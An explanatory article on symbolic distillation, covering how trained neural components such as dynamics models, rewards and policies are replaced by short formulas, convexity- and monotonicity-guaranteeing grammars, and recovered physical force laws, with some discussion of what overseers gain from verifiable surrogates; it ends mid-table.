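# Replacing Learned Neural Components with Verifiable Formulas and Programs

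## What is being replaced, and what would an overseer gain?

Symbolic distillation approximates a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short formula, a decision tree or a small program. The trained network is the *teacher*, and the formula, tree or program is the *surrogate*. *Fidelity* is how closely the two agree on a stated set of inputs, by a stated measure. Much of the work comes from physics. For example, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) recovered known force laws from networks trained on simulated particles. The technique also matters to people who worry about AI safety, because a network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that mean little individually, while a person can read a short formula and a computer can sometimes prove facts about it.

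Most candidates for replacement are of three kinds. A *dynamics model* predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action taken. A *reward model* scores states, actions or outputs, and training uses the scores to favour some behaviours over others. A *policy* chooses the action. The overseer, meaning the person responsible for the system, has a different worry about each.

### The cart and the pole

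A standard test problem in control contains all three. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a horizontal rail. The pole starts hanging down, and a controller must push the cart back and forth to swing the pole up, then keep it upright. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated version in which the controller acts 100 times a second for ten seconds. Five numbers describe the state: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle θ (zero when upright), and the angle's rate of change θ̇. The action is a single number, the force u on the cart.

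The dynamics model takes these six numbers and returns the next state. Zolman and colleagues ended up with five equations, one for each number in the state. The equation for the pole's rotation is:

next θ̇ = θ̇ + 0.148 sin θ − 0.142 u cos θ + 0.005 x u − 0.007 x² u + 0.004 x u cos θ

The sine term represents gravity, which pulls the pole further over once it leans. The next term is the effect of the push, which is strongest when the pole is vertical and falls to zero when it is horizontal. The last three terms depend on the cart's position on the rail, which has no physical basis. They hardly matter near the middle, but at x = 5, the limit the researchers set inside the learned model, the x² term comes to 0.175 u and outweighs the real effect of the push. The equation for the cart also leaves out the pole's effect on it. With no force applied, the cart coasts however hard the pole swings,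 whereas a real pole would drag it about. An overseer wants to know where a dynamics model's predictions go wrong like this, because a policy that trains inside the model also trains on its errors.

For a reward, the overseer wants to know what earns a high score, and above all whether anything unwanted does. The reward for the cart and pole is a product of four factors:

r = (1 + cos θ)/2 × (1 + Ψ₁(x))/2 × (4 + Ψ₂(u))/5 × (1 + Ψ₃(θ̇))/2

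Each Ψ equals 1 near the desired value and falls to 0 away from it, so the reward is zero whenever the pole hangs straight down. If everything else is as desired, the reward is still half its maximum when the cart is far out of place. Using full force reduces the reward by at most a fifth. People wrote this reward by hand. When nobody can write one, developers train a network to do the scoring, and limits like these are no longer visible.

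The policy in this example is a network with 4,674 parameters, and its surrogate is a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients. For states that nobody has tried, the overseer wants to know whether the force ever exceeds what the motor can take and from which starting positions the pole reaches the top. Few people could answer these questions by looking at 55 coefficients. The fitting method favours formulas with few terms, but Zolman and colleagues report that the policies it produced were not sparse. They see the gain more in analysis, because standard methods for finding stability regions and error bounds apply to a polynomial of this size.

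### From network to formula

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turned the procedure into a software package for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. One of its experiments used simulations of four particles whose force on one another weakens with the square of the distance. One part of the network computed a "message" for each pair of particles, and the other computed each particle's acceleration from the sum of its messages. The aim was to find a formula for the messages.

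The user first wraps the chosen part in a SymTorch object, which records the part's inputs and outputs as data pass through the network but doesn't change how it works. Tan and colleagues gave 5,000 recorded examples to PySR, a program for *symbolic regression*, which is a search for a short mathematical expression that fits data. SymTorch runs a separate search for each number the part outputs. In this experiment the search took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip. It returns the best formula found at each length, and the user picks one or leaves the choice to a scoring rule. One command then replaces the original part with the formula, and another restores the original.

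The last step is to retrain the rest of the network, since training signals can pass through the formula. Tan and colleagues tried this on ten signals generated from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. A linear layer compressed the ten signals to three numbers, a small network predicted how they would change, and a second linear layer expanded the prediction back to ten. On test data from the same trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.18 with the small network, 15.65 when formulas replaced it, and 12.66 after 200 more passes through the data to retrain the linear layers around the formulas. All three errors are very small compared with the variance of the signals, about 8,600. But on 200 trajectories from new starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower error than the version with the small network.

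Retraining complicates checking the result. The formulas stayed fixed while the layer that feeds them changed, so the same symbols stood for slightly different quantities afterwards. Any check that depends on what the inputs mean, or on the range they cover, has to come after the last round of training. Cranmer and colleagues instead refitted the formulas' constants to the original data after putting the formulas in, because the small errors of separately fitted parts add up.

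### How the search works

PySR stores a formula as a tree. The top node of 0.148 sin θ is a multiplication with two branches. One branch is the constant, and the other is the sine with θ below it. The tree has four nodes, and each counts as 1 by default, so the formula's complexity is 4. Users can change these weights, so how simple a formula appears depends partly on their choices. SymTorch's default settings count a sine as 3, which raises the same formula's complexity to 6.

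The search imitates natural selection. By default, PySR evolves 31 populations of 27 formulas in parallel, according to its *API Reference*. The program draws fifteen formulas from a population and nearly always takes the fittest, judged on both accuracy and complexity. It then mutates a copy of the chosen formula, for example by swapping an operator, adjusting a constant, adding or deleting a node, or rearranging a branch. Occasionally it makes two formulas exchange branches, which is called crossover. It periodically simplifies the algebra, tunes the constants numerically and lets good formulas migrate between populations. It also keeps the most accurate formula seen at each complexity. The ones that no simpler formula beats on accuracy form the accuracy–complexity frontier, or Pareto front.

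To choose from the frontier, PySR computes a score for each formula against the next shorter one. If the shorter formula has loss L₁ (its average error) and complexity C₁, and the longer one has L₂ and C₂, then:

score = −ln(L₂ / L₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss per unit of added complexity. The upper end of the frontier from the particle experiment illustrates the rule, with scores calculated from the losses Tan and colleagues report.

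| Complexity | Content of the formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | An inverse term in distance and horizontal offset | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Horizontal offset divided by distance cubed | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | The same, times the other particle's mass | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | Vertical offset added, with equal weight | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | Vertical offset given its own weight | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
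| 20 | A small constant added to the mass | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula at complexity 18 ranks first, but only narrowly ahead of the one at complexity 16, which has twice the loss. The complexity-18 formula is correct because the horizontal and vertical components of an inverse-square law each equal an offset divided by the cube of the distance. PySR's default rule considers only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one, which here excludes the complexity-16 formula and leaves only the last two rows.

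The winning formula contains only one mass, although the force between two particles depends on both. Tan and colleagues explain that the inner part had learned accelerations, in which the receiving particle's own mass cancels out, instead of the forces it was designed to learn. The network as a whole predicts equally well either way, so no test of its predictions would have revealed the difference.

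### Imitating a network, fitting data, writing a program

Discussions of this subject often conflate three ways of producing short formulas or programs, which differ in what the result is meant to match. Symbolic distillation fits a formula or program to a network's outputs. Direct fitting uses measurements of the world instead, with no teacher network. A language model that writes a program usually works from a description of the task in words.

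The cart-and-pole example combines the first two. Its cubic policy imitates a network. For the equations of motion, Zolman and colleagues began with 8,000 recorded steps, or 80 seconds, of random pushing and fitted a *dictionary model*, a weighted sum of a few functions from a fixed list. Because these equations don't imitate a network, they can be judged on accuracy but not on fidelity.

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) distinguish distillation from code written by language models. Their method, MIPS, extracts Python programs from small trained networks. The learning happens while the network trains, and the method uses no code written by people. They concede in the preprint that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, since language models can write complicated programs of kinds that MIPS does not attempt. For an overseer,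 the important difference is which system the program is evidence about. A language model might write an excellent pole-balancing program that reveals nothing about the network now doing the balancing. It matters less who runs the distillation. A language model can do that too, since PySR's home page now offers a file of instructions for AI agents.

One reason to train a network first, instead of fitting a formula directly to data, is that the network can supply as many samples as the user wants, at any input and without measurement noise. Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points from each of three physical systems, including heat spreading along a rod, and built the governing equation into the training. The networks then generated enough further data for PySR to recover the exact solutions. The user still has to decide where to sample. Five numbers chosen at random to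 describe the cart and pole will usually include a sine and cosine that don't correspond to any angle, so Zolman and colleagues took states from simulated runs and added a little noise.

The other justification is that a network can break one huge search into several small ones. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a quantity that depends on 100 time steps with five measurements each. An inner function g acts on each step's measurements, and an outer function f acts on the sum of the results. If the search must consider a billion candidates for each function, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with separate parts for f and g supplies inputs and outputs for each part, so two separate searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

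This works only if the network divides the labour as its designer hoped. Cranmer and colleagues tested how well the true forces accounted for the messages inside their particle networks. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the true forces explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in the messages when the network was free to use 100 numbers per message, and 99 per cent when a penalty pushed it to use few. For one system of charged particles, the penalty did not help. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network has divided the labour as hoped. In later experiments by Tan and colleagues, on a force that weakens in proportion to distance, the error was 0.26 with 100-number messages and 0.25 with two-number messages.

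A formula fitted to imitate a network also copies the network's mistakes, to the extent that it is flexible enough to do so. Short formulas often aren't, which probably explains why those of Cranmer and colleagues did better than the network on data unlike the training data. But simulated physics is a favourable case, because there was a short law to find. There may not be one behind a network that scores essays or conversations. Since a formula can do better than the network it imitates, some disagreements between them may be improvements if the formula takes over the job. But every disagreement is a defect if the network stays in use and the formula serves to explain it.

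### The case for oversight

Michaud and colleagues ask how anyone can ensure that an AI model does what its makers intended, and answer that "Without formal proof, we can never be certain." They say most people consider such proof out of reach for powerful systems because networks seem too messy to verify directly and too hard and laborious to turn into verifiable code by hand. They propose to automate the conversion, and present their results as a small step showing that this is not impossible. They assume that someone can state the intended function precisely enough to prove anything about it, which is easy for balancing a pole on a cart but is most of the problem for a system meant to give good advice.

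Proponents expect people to be able to read, check and edit a formula. The stray rail terms and the missing mass are examples of what reading can reveal. But the reader has to know what the inputs stand for. The formulas from the Lorenz experiment fit on three lines, but their variables are coordinates that the network learned, so a term such as 0.82x₁ + 4.16 doesn't refer to anything an overseer would recognise.

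Some checks can be done by hand. With the pole upright and at rest and no force applied, every added term in the rotation equation is zero, so the model correctly keeps the pole balanced. Zolman and colleagues found that an early version of the same model failed this test, with its balance point slightly out of place, because they had collected too little data nearby. Harder questions need an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical and arithmetic statement and either proves it or returns a counterexample. For example, the statement might be that the force stays under the motor's limit whenever the pole is within ten degrees of upright. Solvers can also handle small networks, so the advantage of a formula is one of degree. Some properties need no check if the search is limited to formulas from a *grammar*, a set of rules chosen so that every permitted expression has the property.

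Editing is the benefit with the least evidence so far. Zolman and colleagues note that known resting points of a system become simple linear constraints on the coefficients of a dictionary model, so an engineer can impose them before fitting. If a cart at the end of its rail gets half the reward and an overseer thinks that is too generous, they can change that one factor and leave the other three alone. They would then have to retrain the policy, since it learned under the old reward.

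## How can a grammar guarantee that every formula is convex or monotone?

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, for all inputs x and y and every weight λ between 0 and 1:

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y)

A bowl is convex, and so is a flat slope. A landscape with two valleys is not, because a straight line between the valley floors runs underneath the ridge. Convexity matters when a computer has to minimise a function, for example to find the action with the lowest predicted cost. A method that always moves downhill can end up in the shallower of two valleys, but this can't happen with a convex function because any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is also lowest overall. To maximise a score, the useful property is concavity, and f is concave if −f is convex.

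Monotonicity concerns one input at a time. A function is non-decreasing in an input if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output, and non-increasing if doing so never raises it. For example, if a car's risk score is non-decreasing in speed, then driving faster never lowers the score for any given weather and traffic.

A grammar can guarantee that every formula is convex, or that every formula is monotone, by offering only building blocks that have the property and only ways of joining them that preserve it. No amount of sampling can prove either property for every input, because a violation may lie between the samples.

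### The rules for convexity

The best-known rules of this kind are those of disciplined convex programming (DCP), which Michael Grant, Stephen Boyd and Yinyu Ye introduced in 2006. DCP starts from a library of basic functions, or atoms, with known curvature and monotonicity. For example, x² and eˣ are convex, √x and log x are concave, and a straight line counts as both. Four rules cover most combinations:

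- A sum of convex functions is convex, even if each has its own non-negative weight.
- The maximum of several convex functions is convex.
- h(g(x)) is convex if g is convex and h is both convex and non-decreasing.
- h(g(x)) is also convex if g is concave and h is both convex and non-increasing.

The grammar relies mostly on the third rule, which has a short proof. For any x, y and any λ in [0, 1], g(λx + (1 − λ)y) is at most λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y) because g is convex. Since h is non-decreasing, applying it to both sides preserves their order and gives the first inequality below. The second holds because h is convex.

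h(g(λx + (1 − λ)y)) ≤ h(λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y)) ≤ λh(g(x)) + (1 − λ)h(g(y))

The inequality between the first and last expressions in this chain is the definition of convexity for h(g(x)). The proof does not use derivatives, so it also covers functions with corners, such as |x|.

A computer can apply the rules from the bottom of a formula's tree to the top. The Python package CVXPY does this at every node before it tries to solve a problem, as *CVXPY 1.9* (2026) explains. Here are the steps for exp(x + max(x, −5x) + x²) + 4x:

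| Part | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x, −5x and 4x | Straight lines | Convex (and concave) |
| max(x, −5x) | Maximum of convex functions | Convex |
| x² | Atom | Convex |
| x + max(x, −5x) + x² | Sum of convex functions | Convex |
| exp(x + max(x, −5x) + x²) | Convex, increasing function of a convex one | Convex |
| The whole formula | Sum of convex functions | Convex |

This function falls until x = 0, where it equals 1, and then rises. Because it is convex, it has no lower point anywhere else.

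The rules reject (x² − 1)². Squaring and x² − 1 are both convex, but squaring is non-decreasing only for non-negative numbers, and x² − 1 is negative between −1 and 1. The function is indeed not convex, because it is 0 at −1 and 1 but rises to 1 in between. The rules accept (x² + 1)², because CVXPY also tracks the sign of each part and x² + 1 is always positive.

The rules also reject √(1 + x²), although it is convex, since its second derivative, (1 + x²) to the power −3/2, is always positive. They reject it because the square root is increasing but concave, and no rule allows a concave function of a convex one. The rules are sound, because every function they accept is convex, but incomplete, because they reject some convex functions. The functions they accept are what *Polyak Minorant Method for Convex Optimization* (2023) calls "syntactically convex", meaning that their convexity follows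 from how the formula is written.

The usual remedy is to add atoms. *Convex Optimization in Julia* (2014), which describes a similar package, gives the example of log(eˣ + eʸ). This function is convex, but the rules can't derive that from log and exp alone, so the package lets users add new atoms. Likewise, √(1 + x²) passes if it is written as the length of the vector (1, x), with length as an atom. Another option is to apply rules to second derivatives. *Convexity Certificates from Hessians* (2022) proves that such rules can certify any twice-differentiable function that DCP can. But max(x, −5x) has no second derivative at zero, so this result doesn't cover it.

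### The rules for monotonicity

For monotonicity, the checker works through the tree once for each input. If several functions are non-decreasing, so are their maximum, their minimum and any sum of them with non-negative weights. Composing two non-decreasing functions also gives a non-decreasing function. A minus sign reverses the direction. Composing two non-increasing functions reverses it twice, so the result is non-decreasing.

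Products need more care. If f and g are both non-decreasing and neither is ever negative, their product is non-decreasing as well. When the input rises from s to t:

f(s)g(s) ≤ f(t)g(s) ≤ f(t)g(t)

The first step requires g(s) not to be negative, and the second requires the same of f(t). Without these conditions the rule fails. For example, x is non-decreasing, but x times x falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from −1 to 0. A monotone grammar with products must therefore also track the signs of the factors. The cart-and-pole reward meets the conditions because its four factors are never negative, so raising one factor cannot lower the reward.

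A grammar that guarantees monotone formulas doesn't necessarily guarantee convex ones. If x and y are never negative, xy is non-decreasing in both, but it isn't convex, because it is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and 1 halfway between them. The minimum of x and y is also non-decreasing but not convex. Conversely, |x| is convex but not monotone. A grammar that guarantees both properties has to exclude minima, most products and any atom that decreases as its input increases.

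### Searching within the rules

*DiscoverDCP* (Myhre, 2025) builds the DCP rules into symbolic regression. It uses PySR with a short list of operators: addition, maximum, exponential, square, absolute value, and multiplication by constants or in other forms that preserve convexity. The program checks each formula when it mutates and, if the new version breaks a rule, rejects it or gives it an infinite loss.

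The evidence so far is a synthetic example with one input. Myhre generated noisy data from the function in the table above and fitted a convex quadratic, 61.6x² − 20.4x − 4.9, for comparison. The quadratic falls to about −6.6, although the true function never goes below 1. A short formula from the search, exp(3.2x) + exp(−4.9x), does better; its minimum is about 1.96, near x = 0.05. A longer formula had a structure very similar to the true function's. Myhre suggests judging formulas against the quadratic, which needs 3 coefficients for one input but 231 for twenty. A short formula could look much better in this comparison when there are many inputs, but the example doesn't test this.

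The guarantee may also have a gap. If a weight turned negative while PySR was tuning the constants, a convex formula could become non-convex. Myhre describes checks on mutations but no limits on tuning.

Califano and Ciambella (2026), in *Discovering Thermodynamically Admissible Dissipation Potentials via Grammar-Based Symbolic Regression*, do set such limits. They study materials such as rubber, which turn some of the work done on them into heat. They look for a function φ, the dissipation potential, whose slope φ′(A) gives the rate of internal flow under a force A. The material then loses energy at the rate A × φ′(A), which cannot be negative under the second law of thermodynamics.

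A potential φ obeys the physical law if it is convex, never negative, and zero at A = 0. The tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve. The tangent at A has the value φ(A) − A × φ′(A) at zero, so this value can't exceed φ(0) = 0. Therefore A × φ′(A) ≥ φ(A) ≥ 0.

The grammar has six production rules, each of which lists what a type of expression may consist of:

- A *potential* is a term, a sum of two potentials, or a potential times a positive constant.
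- A *term* is a primitive or a composition.
- A *primitive* is one of eight ready-made functions. They include |A|ᵖ with p at least 1, cosh(aA) − 1, log cosh(aA), sinh²(aA), and a function that stays at zero until the force passes a threshold.
- A *composition* is an outer function applied to an inner expression.
- An *outer function* is uᵠ with q at least 1, eᵘ − 1, cosh(u) − 1, or log(1 + eᵘ) − log 2.
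- An *inner expression* is a primitive, a composition, a sum of two inner expressions, or an inner expression times a positive constant.

For example, the potential cosh(3.27 sinh²(4.65A)) − 1 is a single term formed by composition. Its outer function is cosh(u) − 1, and its inner expression is the constant 3.27 times the primitive sinh²(4.65A). The grammar cannot build (A² − 1)², because no rule allows subtracting 1 from A². One of the eight primitives is δ(√(1 + A²/δ²) − 1), which for δ = 1 is the function that DCP wrongly rejects, √(1 + A²), minus 1 so that it is zero at A = 0.

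The proof that every potential has the required properties uses structural induction. It shows that the simplest expressions have these properties and that every production rule preserves them. Califano and Ciambella first check by calculation that each primitive is convex, never negative, and zero at zero. Adding two such functions, or multiplying one by a positive constant, preserves all three properties. In a composition, the inner expression is never negative, and all four outer functions are convex and non-decreasing for non-negative inputs, so the composition is convex by the proof given earlier. The outer functions are also zero at zero and never negative for these inputs, so the composition has the other two properties as well. Since every potential is built in a finite number of these steps, every potential has all three properties.

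The guarantee depends on which constants are allowed as well as on the production rules. The paper's production rules require only that a is not zero, but with a = −1 the primitive (exp(aA²) − 1)/a becomes 1 − exp(−A²), which levels off and is not convex. This error doesn't affect the results, because the paper's definition of the primitives requires a to be positive and its search keeps a from going negative.

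The search must also keep formulas inside the grammar as they evolve. Califano and Ciambella store each candidate as a list of terms to be summed. Crossover copies a whole term from one parent to the other. Mutation replaces a term with a new one from the grammar, adds a new one, or removes one if there are at least two. Every result is still a sum of valid terms. The numerical tuning keeps weights nonnegative and exponents at least 1. A second induction, over generations, then shows that every candidate stays in the grammar.

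### How well the grammar recovered known formulas

Califano and Ciambella first tried to use simulated measurements to recover potentials they had chosen themselves. They did five runs for each of nine combinations of noise in the measurements and in the material's behaviour.

When the true potential was ½A², 30 of the 45 runs returned a multiple of A², and 14 returned a power of |A| with an exponent very close to 2. The paper's conclusion reports near-exact recovery in 100 per cent of runs, but the results show 44 of 45. The remaining run, at the highest noise level, returned 5.0(cosh(0.446A) − 1), which is almost the same as ½A² for small forces because its expansion begins with 0.497A².

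For ⅔|A|³, 42 of the 45 runs found a single power with an exponent within 0.15 of 3. The other three all had noise in the material's behaviour. For a material that doesn't flow until the force passes a threshold, all 15 runs found the right form and put the threshold within 0.2 per cent of its true value, but these data had no noise.

These tests were favourable because each true potential was one of the library's eight primitives times a constant, and the search was given the material's elastic stiffness. They show that restricting the search to admissible formulas doesn't stop it from finding a simple admissible answer.

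In a harder test on a real material, Califano and Ciambella sheared a silicone rubber filled with iron powder back and forth at four amplitudes and five frequencies, and fitted all 20 recordings at once. Ten searches from different random starting points produced formulas whose average error in predicted stress ranged from 0.082 to 0.104, compared with 0.110 for a standard model with a quadratic potential. The best formula, in effect the cosh and sinh example above, reduced the error by a quarter and beat the standard model in 18 of the 20 conditions. But they held out no recordings, so these figures don't measure how well the formulas predict new data.

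The ten runs produced ten different formulas. Three had the same form, a power of log cosh(aA), with nearly the same constants, while others had little in common. The formulas differ far more outside the tested range, which covered forces below about 0.15 megapascals. At 0.3 megapascals, the best formula gives a potential of roughly 60,000, while one of the log cosh formulas, with only slightly higher error (0.086 against 0.082), gives 0.84. Both are convex and obey the second law. The guarantee rules out impossible materials but leaves a huge range of possible ones, so the formula has to be chosen using the data.

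### Distilling a network that is already convex

Myhre fits formulas to data, as do Califano and Ciambella, so neither project is distillation. Califano and Ciambella suggest, though, that their grammar could supply formulas for trained networks. The closest existing case to this also comes from the study of materials and begins with a network that is convex by design.

The design is a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). In a KAN, each connection carries its own trainable curve, a function of one number, and each node adds up the results. Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can KAN CANs?*, required every curve to be convex and non-decreasing, so that the sum and composition rules make the whole network convex and non-decreasing. A row of control points c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on sets the shape of each curve, and the condition on them is simple:

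cᵢ₊₂ − cᵢ₊₁ ≥ cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ ≥ 0

Each control point must be at least as high as the one before it, and each step up must be at least as large as the previous step. Beyond the last control point, the curve continues as a straight line, so it remains non-decreasing and convex. In tests on simulated elastic materials, Thakolkaran and colleagues found that KANs without these conditions predicted less accurately and sometimes implied negative stiffness, which is physically wrong for these materials.

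In *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ji, Abdolazizi and colleagues (2026) turned such networks into formulas. Their system, iCKAN, trains one network for a material's stored energy and another for its dissipation potential. It then replaces each curve in the networks with an expression of the form c·f(ax + b) + d, choosing the f and four constants that best fit the curve. The options for f include eˣ and powers of x from 1 to 5, which are all convex and non-decreasing for x ≥ 0.

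A dissipation potential must have its minimum at zero, but a function that always increases has no minimum there. Ji and colleagues therefore subtract the function's tangent at zero. The result is still convex, because subtracting a straight line doesn't affect convexity. It also equals zero at the origin and is never negative, because a convex function never drops below its tangent.

To preserve the properties of the curves, Ji and colleagues keep a and c nonnegative. Strictly, this is not enough, because some of the library functions increase only where ax + b is nonnegative. For example, with f(u) = u², a = 1 and b = −1, a curve in the second layer could be (u − 1)². If the first layer outputs x², the result is again (x² − 1)². This is unlikely over the range of the data when the formula closely fits a rising curve. A guarantee would also require a condition on b or a check of the range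 of inputs to each curve.

On synthetic data, replacing the curves with formulas caused almost no loss of accuracy. The error on the full dataset fell from 0.00063 to 0.00038 in one version of the system and rose from 0.00034 to 0.00039 in another. These figures compare predictions with the true stresses, so they measure accuracy, not fidelity to the network. For two real polymers, Ji and colleagues report a modest increase in error. The guarantee is also only partial for one of these polymers. The polymer's stored energy depends on temperature as well as deformation, and the researchers deliberately left the temperature curves free to take any shape. One of these curves was so awkward that they fitted it by hand in two pieces.

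The synthetic test also shows that a formula can be convex and accurate but still wrong. The true stored energy was 0.5 times one measure of deformation plus 0.5 times another. One recovered formula had nearly the right weight on the second measure, 0.503, but replaced the first with a third measure weighted 0.219. The simulated tests stretched the material in only one direction, and the first and third measures probably rose together too closely to distinguish using this data.

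### Checking each candidate instead

A search can also cover ordinary formulas and test each one for the desired property. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) state the property as a condition on derivatives over a box of inputs. For example, a formula is non-decreasing in x if its derivative with respect to x is never negative inside the box. Their programs calculate bounds on the derivative with interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with the range of values it can take. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 5, then x + y lies between 2 and 6.

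The bounds are reliable but often too wide, because the method treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For x between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. The test can therefore reject good formulas. The function x³ − x² + x always rises, because its derivative, 3x² − 2x + 1, never drops below ⅔. But on the range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic only bounds the derivative between −1 and 4, so the formula fails the test. Checking each quarter of the range separately is enough to prove that the function rises there, but with ten inputs, quartering every range would produce more than a million boxes.

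Kronberger and colleagues tried the approach on 19 synthetic and four real-world problems. They tested each final formula at a million random points and counted it as a failure if it broke a condition at any of them. Without the constraints, none of the search methods produced acceptable formulas in every run, and even a little noise made failures more likely. With the constraints, most runs succeeded, but the formulas were less accurate on both the training and test data. In the synthetic problems, the function that generated the data met the conditions, so they didn't exclude the right answer. The loss of accuracy probably comes from the search, which discards formulas with bounds that are too wide and others that might have evolved into something better.

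Kronberger and colleagues describe a method by Błądek and Krawiec (2019) that uses an SMT solver instead. When a candidate breaks a condition, the search adds the solver's counterexample to its training examples. This avoids the problem of wide bounds but requires harder calculations. The method can also handle symmetry, which Kronberger and colleagues' own programs can't.

Checking each formula allows far more formulas than a grammar does, including those with subtractions and products that happen not to break convexity or monotonicity. However, the guarantee covers only the box of inputs checked, and every candidate needs a new check. A grammar's guarantee holds wherever the inputs meet the rules' conditions, which is often everywhere, and takes almost no computation per formula.

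If a grammar didn't restrict the search, the winning formula would have to be checked for convexity afterwards. *Extended Formulations in Mixed-integer Convex Programming* (2015) notes that this check is NP-hard for arbitrary formulas, so no known method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. A computer can easily check a single point by calculating the second derivatives and confirming that the function doesn't curve downwards in any direction, but convexity requires this to hold at every point. Even for polynomials of degree four, this means deciding whether a second polynomial, which depends on both the position and the direction, can ever be negative. Questions of this form can encode very hard puzzles, such as whether a crowd contains a group of a given size who all know one another, so a fast test for convexity would solve those puzzles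 too.

Checking convexity is routine for a polynomial with one input and manageable for many formulas with two or three, but it gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The case for a grammar is therefore strongest for formulas with many inputs, where nobody has yet shown that a search like Myhre's works well.

### When the teacher doesn't have the property

The network that Ji and colleagues distilled was already convex, so a convex formula could in principle match it. Most networks aren't guaranteed to be convex. If the network being distilled isn't, every convex surrogate must differ from it somewhere, and a few of the network's values are sometimes enough to show by how much.

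Suppose the teacher computes f(x) = (x² − 1)² for x between −1.5 and 1.5, and let g be any convex function whose error is never more than E. The teacher's values at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0. So g(−1) and g(1) can be at most E, while g(0) must be at least 1 − E. Because g is convex, its value at 0 can't exceed the average of its values at −1 and 1:

1 − E ≤ g(0) ≤ (g(−1) + g(1))/2 ≤ E

It follows that E is at least 0.5. A longer formula, a larger library or a better search cannot bring it below that. The formula max(0.5, 8|x| − 10.8) passes the DCP rules and achieves this limit, with a worst error of exactly 0.5 on this range.

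The argument works for any three evenly spaced points on a line. A convex surrogate's worst error is at least half the amount by which the teacher's middle value exceeds the average of the outer two. A non-decreasing surrogate's worst error is at least half the teacher's largest fall as the input increases. This teacher falls from 1.5625 at −1.5 to 0 at −1, so a non-decreasing surrogate's worst error would be at least 0.78. Querying the teacher before a search can reveal such violations, and a large one shows that the chosen grammar can't produce a faithful copy.

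If the material, cost or risk really is convex, the disagreement is an improvement, because the teacher's bump at 0 is an error. But if the bump is real, minimising the formula can give the wrong answer. The formula has its minimum value, 0.5, everywhere from −1.41 to 1.41, so a solver may return x = 0 as a global minimum of the formula, although the teacher's value is higher at 0 than anywhere else in that interval.

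## How well do formulas replace learned models of dynamics?

Formulas have replaced learned dynamics models most successfully where the system obeys a short law and the network has a separate component for each part of that law. Cranmer and colleagues pioneered this with graph networks, the design used in the particle experiment described earlier. A graph network computes a message for each pair of particles, then computes each particle's acceleration from the sum of its messages. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, in which a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces from every other particle divided by its mass.

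This structure lets a search fit the two functions separately and keeps each search small. The message function takes only two particles at a time, however many the simulation contains, and the same function applies to every pair. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression on the raw particle data, without a network, fails to find the forces.

### Recovering force laws

Cranmer and colleagues simulated four or eight particles under six kinds of force. In one simulation, springs with a natural length of 1 connected the particles in two dimensions. The search returned this formula for the main component of the message:

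1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical offsets between two particles, and r is the distance between them. Apart from small errors in the constants, the formula equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The second factor is zero at r = 1, where the spring is relaxed. The formula as a whole is the spring force measured along a tilted axis, because training does not constrain which axes the network uses. For a force that switches off at short range, the search also found the condition r > 2, which matches the simulation.

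Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four forces and five training methods. Each message should contain two components, so each method could yield up to eight correct formulas across the four forces.

| Training method | Correct forms, out of 8 | Prediction error on springs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers per message | 4 | 0.24 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 | 0.20 |
| 100 random numbers, with a penalty for straying from a standard bell curve | 4 | 7.29 |
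| Two numbers per message | 8 | 0.16 |
| 100 numbers, pruned to two during training | 8 | 0.23 |

Some of the formulas counted as correct have minor flaws, such as a small extra constant or a missing direction. On springs, the third method had about thirty times the first one's error, yet its two messages gave the horizontal and vertical parts of the force, while both of the first method's messages gave only the vertical part. Pruning worked as well as fixing the message size in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many numbers the true interaction needs, although the pruning in these tests stopped at the correct number.

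Tan and colleagues also helped the search by giving it the offsets and the distance instead of raw coordinates, so it didn't have to discover that forces depend on relative position.

### A new formula for dark matter

These tests had known answers. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without one, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, known as halos. They wanted to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which measures how much more matter there is around it than average. The search produced a new formula:

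δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e is the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, r is the distance to that neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the masses within about 60 million light years. Some of the improvement may come from greater flexibility, since the new formula has seven constants instead of three and includes more distant neighbours. A second new formula, which used halo speeds instead of masses, had an error of 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed one.

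Cranmer and colleagues then removed the 20% of halos with the highest overdensity and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training halos | Error on the removed halos |
|---|---|---|
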